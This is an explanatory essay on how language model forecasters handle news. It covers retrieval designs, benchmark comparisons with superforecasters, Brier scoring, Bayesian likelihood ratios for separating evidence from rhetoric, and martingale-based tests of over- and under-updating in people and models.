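# Can a language model forecaster tell news that should move its estimate from mere rhetoric?

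## How language models forecast, and how well

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing news, history and experience. People use it when there is too little data for a statistical model, as with a coming election, a war or a change of policy. Governments and companies act on such forecasts, and since the early 2020s researchers have tried producing them with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model forecaster is one of these models, alone or inside a larger system, that gives probabilities for future events. Its training stops at some date, so most of what it can use about recent events is text found by a search. Its forecasts therefore depend a good deal on how it treats that text.

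In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave several models questions from prediction markets twice, once alone and once with up to ten news snippets. In one case, from the spring of 2025, the question was "Tariffs on China above 150% by end of June?" Without news, the model answered no, citing precedent and obstacles to making policy. They report that with news it switched to yes, with a confidence of 0.65, because headlines called a rise to 150% "likely". No such tariff took effect by the deadline, and Karkar and Chopra classify the error as overweighting rumour.

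The paper's reasoning trace for the same question shows a less dramatic change. The model answers no both times, but its probability of a yes rises from 12% to 42%. The trace also dates the question to 11 April, whereas the main text describes headlines from late April and May, so the two may describe different runs. In both versions the forecast moved away from the truth, but it is harder to say whether it moved for a bad reason. According to the trace, the snippets included reports that the American rate had already jumped to 125% or 145%, and anyone who learns that a rate stands at 145% should think 150% more likely than before. Some of the 30-point rise was probably a sensible response to that fact, and some may have been a response to the excited coverage, but we can't tell from the final number how much each contributed.

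### Questions and scores

A forecasting question has to be worded so that its outcome can't be disputed. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a typical example in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*: "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?" A background paragraph mentions SpaceX's launch licence and a first attempt that failed because of a frozen valve. Under the question's criteria, the answer is yes if the rocket leaves the pad intact and under its own power before 11:59pm Eastern Time on 30 April. The question opened on 17 April, and its resolution (the official yes or no outcome) was yes on the 20th. The model was given no such criteria for the tariff question, and much of its reasoning was about whether a duty on a single Chinese product would count.

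Platforms such as Metaculus, Polymarket and Manifold publish thousands of these questions and combine their users' probabilities into a crowd forecast, which is hard to beat. Halawi and colleagues cite a Metaculus analysis in which the combined forecast of all forecasters consistently beat that of only the best five, ten or thirty.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast f and the outcome o, where o is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. For the two forecasts in the tariff trace:

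Forecast 12%, outcome no: (0.12 − 0)² = 0.0144

Forecast 42%, outcome no: (0.42 − 0)² = 0.1764

Someone who forecasts 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25. The score rewards honesty because, if an event's true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p. The second term comes from chance, and no skill can remove it. On an event with a true probability of 70%, even a perfect forecaster expects to score 0.21. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, and every serious comparison averages over many questions.

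A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events it puts at 70% happen, and likewise at other levels. Researchers check this by sorting forecasts into bins, comparing the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that occurred, and averaging the gaps. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events will happen. For example, if it knows that 30% of the questions on a list resolve yes, it can achieve excellent calibration on that list by answering 30% to every question.

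### From question to probability

Later forecasting systems still broadly follow the design of the one Halawi and colleagues built in 2024. The first step is retrieval. A model writes search queries, some directly from the question and others from sub-questions, so for an election it searches for campaign finances and economic indicators as well as polls. The system sends these queries to news databases and, in tests on past questions, admits only articles published before the simulated forecast date. A cheaper model then rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, the system drops the low scorers, and the cheaper model summarises the rest. The forecasting model receives the question, its resolution criteria and the top summaries, most relevant first, and writes out its reasoning before giving a probability. The system combines several such forecasts using a trimmed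 mean, an average that limits the pull of extreme values.

The forecasting model receives only another model's summary, which leaves out most of what the journalist wrote. The summary may keep the word "likely" but omit that the claim came from an anonymous official.

Adding search and fine-tuning to a language model improves its forecasts on average. Without search, the best of the 14 models that Halawi and colleagues tested scored 0.208, while the human crowd scored 0.149 (lower is better). Their full system, which used search and included a model fine-tuned on forecasts that had beaten the crowd, scored 0.179. Averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's gave 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone.

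*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer design from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents (models that choose their own next step) research the question independently, each choosing its searches based on what it has already found. Single runs were unstable. An agent might miss a key piece of information, use a wrong base rate (how often events of this kind have happened in the past), or produce an outlier by chance. Averaging many runs greatly reduced this problem. Asking a model to read all the forecasts and settle on one was substantially less accurate than a plain average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. In the final design, a supervisor looks for points on which the agents disagree and runs further searches to settle them.

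The same team found that models often forecast too close to 50%, giving 60%, for example, when the true probability is something like 85%. A final statistical step, Platt scaling, pushes the combined forecast away from 50% along a fixed curve, which improves forecasts on average. But the curve does not depend on the evidence behind a forecast, so it raises a 70% forecast based on a rumour as much as one based on a signed order.

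Designers also try to build caution into the instructions. Metaculus publishes the prompt that its own bots receive for yes-or-no questions, which presents the news summary as a research assistant's report. Before answering, the model must write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and one scenario for each outcome. According to the prompt, good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time."

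### How good the systems are in late 2026

Most of the evidence comes from two ongoing comparisons with skilled humans. ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Epoch AI notes that this rules out contamination from training data. Half are market questions, taken from prediction platforms, and half are dataset questions, which software generates from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. Models are compared with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests.

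In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. These tests found no significant difference, but that does not establish that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

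The institute last collected the superforecasts used in this comparison in 2024, and has since relied on a statistical adjustment that it says grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raised the same problem a week later, adding that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly revised their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but its objection is valid within limits.

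The Metaculus tournaments avoid the problem, because professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season and the organisers hide the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Metaculus picks the ten best bots using questions that the professionals did not answer, then compares their combined forecast with that of ten professionals. The head-to-head score uses the platform's own points rather than the Brier score. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Metaculus gives 95% intervals for the seasons up to spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) adds the latest season.

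| Season | Bot team's score per question | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | two-sided p = 0.935 |

The summer gap of 0.26 points is tiny, but the sample could not have detected a moderate one. Assuming an ordinary t-test, the gap's p-value implies a standard error of a little over 3 points, so either side could truly lead by up to about 6 points. The large change came between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and the change from spring to summer is well within chance (p = 0.784).

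The score depends heavily on picking the best bots. When Wilson pooled all 274, it fell to −12.08. Ranked individually, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot, compared with nine in spring.

Observers' opinions have moved with the results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his view of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He works with an AI forecasting company, and he compares the bots' high places in another contest, the Metaculus Cup, to exhibition results. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) went further, writing in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. He makes an exception for conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), on which a test about a year earlier had found models significantly worse.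 For traditional questions, rough parity between the best systems and the best people fits both sets of numbers.

### What an average score leaves out

A Brier score depends only on the forecast and the outcome, not on the reasons for the forecast. A model can therefore score well on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the market price, since the prompt normally includes the price from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment cited an earlier finding by the institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated that a forecaster who returned the price unchanged would score 70.93, on an index where 100 is perfect and a constant 50% earns 50. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so nearly all their apparent skill on these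 questions came from the price, and they would have scored higher by copying it.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who also had the prices, were exceptions, both scoring about five points above the copying line. Dominus also warns that a forecast close to the market price does not prove copying, since independent research can lead to the same number.

Errors like the one in the tariff trace are even harder to find in an average score. The move from 12% to 42% worsened the score on that question by 0.162, but it changes the mean over a tournament of 99 questions by less than 0.002. If the tariff had gone up, the same move would have improved the score from 0.774 to 0.336 and looked like skill. A system that overreacts to forceful headlines will get both kinds of result, so its average will depend partly on how often the headlines happened to be right. To learn what moved a forecast,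 evaluators have to record the probability before and after the model reads a given text, and they need a standard for how far that text should have moved it.

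## What makes news worth an update

Bayes' rule supplies that standard. A forecaster starts with a prior, the probability of the event before reading the new text, and asks how much more probable the report is if the event will happen than if it will not. The answer is the likelihood ratio. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, p/(1 − p), where 10% becomes 1 to 9. Prior odds times the likelihood ratio give the posterior odds, which convert back into the posterior, the probability after reading. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

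posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log(likelihood ratio)

The last term is the update a forecaster should make after reading the report, which I. J. Good calls the weight of evidence in *Weight of Evidence*. Alan Turing used the ratio for codebreaking in 1941 and measured its logarithm in decibans, with ten decibans equal to a ratio of ten. A ratio of 20 is 13 decibans. A ratio of 5 to 4 is about one deciban, which Good thought was roughly the smallest weight a person can notice. Using a criminal trial as his example, he could not see what else might matter about a piece of evidence besides its probability if the defendant is guilty and its probability if the defendant is innocent.

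Percentage points are a poor measure of an update. Good compares a move from 50% to 75% with a move from 75% to 100%. Both cover 25 points, but the first triples the odds and the second reaches certainty. In the tariff trace, the move from 12% to 42% multiplied the odds by 5.3. That was right only if those snippets were about five times as likely to appear if the tariff was coming than if it wasn't.

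A probability can also remain low after a large update. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) gives the example of Marfan syndrome, which affects about one person in 15,000. An eye abnormality is ten times as common among people with the syndrome, but a doctor who finds one should still put the probability of Marfan below 0.1%.

### A signed decree

Suppose the question is whether a government will ban exports of a mineral by the end of the year, and a forecaster starts at 10%. A news site then reports that the president has signed a decree imposing the ban. Assume for now that the site never makes mistakes. If the ban is coming, such a report appears with probability 0.40, because the government might instead act later or by another route. If the ban isn't coming, the report appears with probability 0.02, because a court occasionally blocks a signed decree. The numbers are invented.

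Likelihood ratio: 0.40 / 0.02 = 20

Posterior odds: 1/9 × 20 ≈ 2.2, or 69%

Now suppose that the site sometimes gets it wrong, and that a false report of a signing appears with probability 0.05 whether or not the ban is coming. Counting true and false reports as separate possibilities:

Likelihood ratio: (0.40 + 0.05) / (0.02 + 0.05) = 0.45 / 0.07 ≈ 6.4

Posterior odds: 1/9 × 6.4 ≈ 0.71, or 42%

The possibility of error raises the numerator by an eighth but multiplies the denominator by 3.5. It also limits how far any report from this site should move the estimate. Even if no court ever blocked a decree, so that a real signing guaranteed the ban, the ratio would be only 0.45/0.05 = 9 and the posterior 50%.

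An error rate of 5% does this much damage because real signings are rare too. Of all the reports of a signing that the forecaster could expect to see, 46% would be false. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, describe the same problem in forensic science. In their example, police search a database and find a suspect whose DNA reportedly matches a profile that only one person in a billion shares. The prior odds that the sample came from the suspect are 1 to 1,000. If laboratories never made mistakes, the match would raise those odds to a million to one. If they falsely report a match once in 10,000 comparisons, the odds rise only to 10 to one. For a profile that one person in 1,000 shares, the same error rate hardly matters, lowering the odds from 1.00 to 0.91. By the same reasoning, checking a news source is most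 useful when the fact it reports would be decisive.

### Rhetoric and its hard cases

Suppose the site also calls the decree "stunning" and the ban "inevitable". If it uses such language in 60% of its reports of a signing, whether or not a ban follows, this multiplies both probabilities in the ratio by 0.6. The ratio is now 0.27/0.042, still 6.4, so the posterior stays at 42%. Rhetoric here means any feature of a text that leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged. This definition doesn't depend on the writer's intentions, and a sober style can be rhetoric as easily as a lurid one.

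Scott Alexander made a similar distinction in an essay that Ravid quotes in *Asymmetric Weapons*. He wrote that logical debate, unlike rhetoric, is stronger in the hands of the good guys. The definition by likelihood ratio makes that idea measurable, but it also means that a confident tone or a vivid phrase is sometimes evidence.

Ahern and Sosyura (2015), in *Rumor Has It*, traced 501 merger rumours from 2000 to 2011 back to the first article to report each one, and checked whether a public bid for the company followed within a year. It did for 167, or 33%. Rumours were less likely to come true when the article used weak words such as "maybe" and "appears", and more likely when it named a price or described advanced negotiations. Rumours about large, famous companies were also less likely to come true, perhaps because newspapers will print a story on weaker evidence if more people want to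 read it. If so, the drama of a story counts slightly against it. Investors did not fully allow for any of this. Share prices jumped on the day of the average rumour and then fell 1.4% over the next ten days.

A forecaster who strips out every "maybe" to get at the facts throws away evidence. Suppose a ministry's spokeswoman sounds certain in 80% of the cases where a ban follows and 40% of those where none does. If she sounds certain about a new decree, the odds of a ban double, and a forecast of 42% should rise to 59%. If her successor sounds certain every time, his certainty is no evidence of a ban, even if his statement matches hers word for word. The forecaster can't tell these cases apart from the transcript alone and has to know how each of them usually talks.

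The same difficulty affects experiments that reword a fact to see whether a model's forecast moves. When the experimenter assigns the wording at random, it carries no information about the outcome. But the model isn't told this, and in ordinary news an official's confidence may well be informative, so a small response to tone isn't necessarily an error.

Threats are even harder to judge, because the speaker chooses the words to be believed. Someone who is bluffing will say the decision is final, just as someone who means it would. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *When Is a Tariff Threat Not a Tariff Threat?* gives an example from January 2026, when Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries that trade with Iran, "effective immediately", and did not follow up. Even a sincere threat may not be carried out if the other side gives in.

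A tariff threat can still be evidence that a tariff is coming. Bloomberg's *Trump Carries Out One in Four Tariff Threats* (2026) covers 49 threats and new trade investigations since Trump's election in November 2024. He followed through on about a quarter, and had withdrawn or not yet imposed about 43%. If that rate applies to a new threat, a forecaster who gave the tariff a 10% chance beforehand should move to about 25%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 3. That update is for the threat itself. More forceful wording adds little, and a larger threat may justify a smaller update, since the Bloomberg analysts found that he generally retreated from his most attention-grabbing threats.

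When an article says only that someone said the ban is coming, the claim deserves less weight than a confirmed signing. How much less depends on the source, which the reader may know nothing about. One approach from *Knowledge through social networks* is to assume that an unknown source is right about 66% of the time, on the grounds that people would hardly bother to talk to each other if they weren't right more often than not. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.66/0.34, or about 1.9, which raises a forecast of 10% to 18%.

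The other way is to judge the source by how plausible its claim is. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) describe a model in which a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one tosses a coin. If a reader gives the ban a 10% chance, thinks the source is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and hears it say that the ban is coming, the forecast should rise to 25%. The probability that the source is reliable should fall from 50% to 17%, because a coin-tosser is more likely than a truth-teller to assert something improbable. Collins and colleagues tested this by showing people claims, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, attributed to either a nurse or a drug addict. Participants trusted a claim less when it came from a poor source, and they also trusted a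 source less after it made an unexpected claim.

A source's motive matters as well as its competence, and *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* includes the direction and strength of a source's bias alongside its expertise. A trader with a stockpile to sell would say the ban was likely whether or not it was coming.

Silverman's *Lies, Damn Lies, Viral Content* found that many news organisations declare a rumour true in the headline but hedge it in the body of the article. A forecasting system that keeps only the headline will treat the rumour as a confirmed event.

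Copied reports need a different correction. The 501 rumours Ahern and Sosyura studied produced 2,142 articles, more than four each, and later articles typically cited an earlier one. Suppose a second site rewrites the story about the decree without doing its own reporting. If a forecaster counts the rewrite as fresh evidence and multiplies by 6.4 again, the forecast rises from 42% to 82%. If sites copy true and false stories equally often, the forecast should stay at 42%.

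Weights of evidence can be added only when the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both if the event will happen and if it won't. Two honest reports of the same decree aren't independent, because both depend on whether the president signed it. Suppose a second site checks for itself, always reports a real signing, and, if there was no signing, independently reports one with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio for both reports together is then (0.40 + 0.0025)/(0.02 + 0.0025), about 18, and the posterior is 67%. Further confirmation of the signing can move the posterior toward 69% but not past it, because the courts may still block a signed decree.

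A report is no reason to update if the prior already includes it. If the forecaster took the 10% from a market price an hour after the story broke, traders had probably already read the story, so updating on it would count it twice. News can also affect a price before publication, which is why Ahern and Sosyura controlled for the rise in a company's share price before the first article appeared.

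A prior also accounts for the chance of news that hasn't arrived yet. With the numbers above, a forecaster at 10% should expect a report of a signing with probability 10.8%. If no report appears by the time one would be expected, the forecast should drop to about 6%. The two possible posteriors, 42% with a report and 6% without, average to the original 10% when weighted by their probabilities. This must hold for any consistent forecaster, because someone who expects to be at 15% tomorrow should be at 15% today. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier experiments on artificial data in which language models violated it.

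An argument can justify an update even if it contains no new facts. Suppose someone points out that a decree lapses unless parliament approves it within 30 days, and that parliament is in recess until January. A perfect reasoner who knew both facts would already have combined them. Real forecasters overlook such connections, and when they see one they should move to the estimate they would have made had they noticed it earlier. They can check the connection, so the writer's confidence is no further evidence. If the argument is too long or technical to check, its persuasiveness is weak evidence, because a skilled advocate could have made a persuasive case for either side.

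A model's own reasoning can also change its forecast without any new facts. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason through each case five separate times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each. About half of the variation in the answers on a given case depended on which reasoning preceded them. Some of the reasoning may have caught a real oversight, but reasoning that led to different probabilities for the same case can't all have been right. Neither model was among the strongest available in 2026.

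### Whether the standard applies to language models

Some philosophers doubt that it makes sense to hold a language model to Bayes' rule. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational, from a toaster, which is arational because norms of rationality don't apply to it. Those norms apply only to systems with beliefs, which are states that are defective if false. On this account, a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, because a false picture of the world isn't defective if it helps the model predict the next word.

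Hofweber and colleagues accept that if a model's training rewards truthful answers, its probabilities at any one moment ought to be consistent, so that the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to one. They rely on a theorem showing that if a set of probabilities breaks the axioms of probability, some other set gets a better Brier score whatever happens.

They do not extend this to updating. Bayes' rule governs the response to evidence, which people get by observing the world or learning from others. The argument is that language models don't perceive anything, and that when engineers retrain or edit a model, they change it from outside without giving it reasons. Until someone can explain what evidence is for a language model, the rule doesn't apply to it.

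The objection applies better to an edited model than to a forecaster that reads the news. The forecaster's internal settings stay fixed while it reads, and an article is testimony, which Hofweber and colleagues count as one way people acquire evidence. They could answer that processing a text differs from learning from its writer, and whether it does remains an open question.

People who use the forecasts need a system to be rational only in the thinner sense that Hofweber and colleagues describe, in which a system is rational if it does what it is supposed to do. In the decree example, a ban follows 42% of the reports. A system that answers 69% each time adds about 0.07 to its expected Brier score, whatever is going on inside it. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models' tendency to agree with their users, takes this approach. It treats the probabilities that a model gives when asked as the model's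 "beliefs", and compares the model's posteriors with those that Bayes' rule yields from the model's own priors.

Tracking a model's stated probability is useful only if it reliably predicts what the model will do next. Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case, representing the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For highly capable models, it ranked those answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of that predictive power. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all this and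 still deny that the models believe anything.

The sceptic's question still matters somewhat in practice, because knowing why a system's outputs have been good gives people more reason to trust it on unfamiliar material than knowing only that they have been good.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models come closer to following the rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that stronger models are mostly coherent within a single conversation but don't update accurately. As they gathered results in two test environments, the probability they gave to the true answer fell more than 30 percentage points behind an ideal Bayesian benchmark. Letting the models reason at length helped substantially in one of the environments, a game of twenty questions.

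A model can also follow Bayes' rule and still update by the wrong amount. If it took the word "stunning" as a sign of truth, it would overreact to the decree even if it then applied the rule perfectly. To catch that mistake, an evaluator needs likelihood ratios that don't come from the model. These are given in an invented example, but for real news someone has to estimate them, either by counting outcomes, as the studies of mergers and tariffs did, or by relying on the judgement of people with a record of updating well.

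## How forecasting tournaments judge updates

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) is probably the largest study of how people revise forecasts about real events. Its data come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The study covers 481 questions, mostly on geopolitics, and 515 volunteers who worked without seeing each other's forecasts. They could revise a forecast at any time until the question closed. The project scored each standing forecast every day, so forecasters who reacted slowly to news got worse scores.

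Atanasov and colleagues measured how often people updated, how far they moved each time, and how often they confirmed a forecast by re-entering it. In their example, a forecaster gives Bashar al-Assad a 25% chance of losing power by a certain date, enters 25% again, goes up to 45%, then drops to 9%. This counts as three distinct forecasts and one confirmation, with an average step of 28 points. The typical volunteer made two forecasts per question and moved 20 points between them.

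The most accurate forecasters made smaller, more frequent updates. To check that this pattern didn't depend on particular questions, the researchers measured habits on a random half of each person's questions and accuracy on the other half. They used a Brier score with values twice those of the common version, so a constant 50% scores 0.5 on a yes-or-no question, and lower is better. People who made small, frequent updates scored 0.292, compared with 0.432 for those who made large, infrequent ones. Superforecasters, the top 2% of each season, made 5.1 forecasts per question with an average update of 11 points.

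Atanasov and colleagues warn that simply telling people to make small updates would not make them more accurate. Forecasters who made small updates had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. When the researchers recalculated everyone's record with each update 30% smaller, the final forecasts got up to 4% worse. Making the updates 20% to 30% larger improved them by 0.3%. A randomly chosen half of the volunteers also received an hour of training on finding base rates, combining sources and revising forecasts, which did make them more accurate. The training never recommended small updates, but trained forecasters made updates 12% smaller, and the researchers estimate that the smaller updates account for about 29% of the gain in accuracy.

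Forecasters who updated often started out no more accurate than the others but ended up more accurate. They also logged in more often and clicked on more news links, so update frequency was partly a sign of effort. Update frequency is much less informative about a language model forecaster, which can produce a new forecast every hour if someone schedules it.

The size of a single update is also a poor guide to whether it was right. A reader of the report about the signed decree was right to go from 10% to 42% in one step. Most of the tournament's questions ended with the status quo intact, and news about them tended to arrive gradually. The researchers note that different habits might work better for forecasting clinical drug trials, where most of the information comes from a few announcements.

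### Checking a forecaster against itself

Nobody knows what the correct probability for a real question was on a given day, so economists have looked for errors they can detect in a series of forecasts without knowing it. One approach uses the martingale property, the rule that the average of the possible next forecasts should equal the current one.

A forecast can drift in one direction for weeks even when its expected change is zero. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance of happening within ten weeks and thinks it equally likely to happen in each week if it hasn't happened already. If the first week passes without the event, the forecast should fall to 27.5%. There is a 96.5% chance of that fall and a 3.5% chance that the event happens and the forecast rises to 100%, which average to 30%. A steady decline on a question with a deadline is therefore no sign of bias, and an evaluator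 has to look at average moves over many questions.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned the property into a limit on how much a forecast should move. They measure movement by squaring each change and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a forecast of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If p is the current forecast and q the next one, and q equals p on average, then:

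average of (q − p)² = average of q² − p² = p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q)

So the expected squared movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. No uncertainty remains once a question resolves, so the expected squared movement over the question's whole life is p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. For a forecast that starts at 30%, that is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

The figure is the same no matter how the news arrives. Suppose one report will come out before the question resolves. If it is good news, which has a probability of one third, the forecast should rise to 60%. Otherwise the forecast should fall to 15%.

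| Path of the forecast | Probability | Squared movement |
|---|---|---|
| 30% → 60% → yes | 0.200 | 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 |
| 30% → 60% → no | 0.133 | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 |
| 30% → 15% → yes | 0.100 | 0.0225 + 0.7225 = 0.745 |
| 30% → 15% → no | 0.567 | 0.0225 + 0.0225 = 0.045 |

The average movement across the four paths, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.21. Suppose another forecaster overreacts to the same report, going to 80% or 5%. The probabilities of the outcomes are unchanged, but this forecaster's movement averages 0.31, which is 48% more. The excess comes from moving too far on the news and then moving back when the outcome goes the other way.

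High total movement on one question proves little, since a rational forecaster will follow the 0.745 path one time in ten. Augenblick and Rabin prove that on a question that starts at 50%, a rational forecaster's total movement will exceed 2.07 at most 5% of the time. That threshold is more than eight times the expected movement of 0.25, so in practice the test needs many questions.

"Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating" tests whether forecasts move more or less than they should, given how much uncertainty falls along the way. The estimates of 3,408 Good Judgment forecasters moved 20% more than they should have. Forecasters whose estimates moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second half, which suggests a lasting habit. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, while an algorithm's live odds for baseball games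 moved about 7% too little.

The excess movement is compatible with the recalculation by Atanasov and colleagues, in which slightly larger updates would have helped, because the two analyses measure different things. Enlarging every step by the same factor changes the last forecast by an amount that depends only on its net distance from the first, while the movement test counts every step. Someone who goes from 50% to 80%, drops back to 60%, and then sees the event happen has moved a lot and still ended up too low.

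Part of the explanation may be that people respond too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found this pattern in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. A forecaster with both habits would overreact to minor stories and update too little after a decisive event.

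### Results for language models

A model can also be tested for moves that are predictable from its current forecast. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, did this with a regression across many questions:

update = constant + M × prior + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero for a consistent forecaster. A positive slope means high forecasts tend to rise relative to low ones. If M is 0.05, forecasts of 80% and 20% move 3 points further apart on average. He et al. call this entrenchment, because the model's later reasoning tends to favour its initial leaning. A negative slope means high and low forecasts tend to move closer together.

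The study tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two versions of Llama 4, all well behind the best models of late 2026. The questions came from Metaculus and Polymarket, from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and from decisions on which papers a machine learning conference should accept. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. It was given no special instructions, told to consider that it might be wrong, or told to argue only for its existing view. A separate model then read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step.

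On the forecasting questions, step-by-step reasoning gave a positive slope in all 18 combinations of model and instructions, and 15 of the slopes were statistically significant. The average slope was 0.037 per step, enough to push forecasts of 20% and 80% about 2 points further apart at each step. Instructions to argue one side generally made the slope steeper. Debate removed the pattern; 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none were significant. Entrenchment was stronger on the Reddit questions, where the average slope for step-by-step reasoning was 0.103.

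Larger slopes went with less accurate forecasts. For step-by-step forecasting, He and colleagues report a relationship in which a slope of zero corresponds to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 to one worse than 0.25. These models did about as well as someone who always answers 50%, which earns a score of 0.25. The link held when the researchers controlled for the model, the instructions and the method of reasoning. But a positive slope isn't always harmful. The Bridgewater team found that models often start too close to 50%, and a model that reasons from 60% to a correct 85% also produces a positive slope.

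The experiment is only indirectly about news, because the models received no new outside evidence between steps. The scores therefore measure the effect of the models' own arguments. If a forecast climbs because the model keeps producing reasons for it, those reasons can work much like rhetoric. *From Drift to Coherence* uses the martingale property in a similar way, checking whether a model's successive answers drift. In the experiment, DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason at length, showed significantly less entrenchment than the other models, so the results may overstate the problem in newer models trained the same way.

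In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied both tests to models that did receive new data. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments to find the best protein, catalyst or set of reaction conditions, and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. A judge model estimated from each model's reasoning the probability it assigned to each ingredient or setting being part of the best combination. The researchers also inferred these probabilities from the experiments the models chose, and the two measures largely agreed.

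All five models overreacted to the data. Their beliefs moved more than their uncertainty fell, and the regression slope was negative at every step. The first results moved beliefs about three times as far as later ones. The pattern held when the researchers disguised the chemistry as an abstract puzzle with options such as "Lamborghini" and "birch", so it didn't depend on what the models knew about chemistry.

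Random error in the measured beliefs can also look like overreaction. Suppose a model's real estimate is 60% and the judge reads it as 65%. The judge's next reading is likely to be closer to 60%, so an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a fall. That makes the slope negative and adds movement. Akke and colleagues simulated a perfectly rational agent with noisy readings, and the standard calculations gave a slope of −0.035 and excess movement of 0.024 per step. Their corrected calculations brought both close to zero. The overreaction they report for real models remains after this correction, which assumes that the judge's errors average out and are independent between steps.

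Noise of this kind can't easily explain the entrenchment He and colleagues found, because it pushes the slope in the opposite direction. Akke and colleagues suggest that the two findings are compatible because models become more entrenched when they have only their own reasoning and overreact when they receive data. That is plausible, but the studies also used different models and very different tasks. A forecaster that reads an article and then reasons about it might do both, but neither study tested that.

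### What the tests can't tell apart

A result of 20% too much movement could have several causes. Augenblick and Rabin describe some of them by putting two weights into Bayes' rule:

posterior log-odds = a × prior log-odds + b × log(likelihood ratio)

A rational forecaster gives both the prior (a) and the evidence (b) a weight of 1. If the prior is 20% and the likelihood ratio is 4, they should move to 50%. Someone who counts the evidence double (b = 2) goes to 80%. Someone who gives the prior half its proper weight (a = 0.5) goes to 67%, even though they judged the evidence correctly. Both will move too much on average. In one simulation, giving the prior 5% too little weight produced 14% too much movement, and giving each piece of evidence 15% too much weight produced 16%. The remedies would differ, because a forecaster who underweights the prior needs reminding of the base rate, while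 one who overweights the evidence needs to read the news more sceptically.

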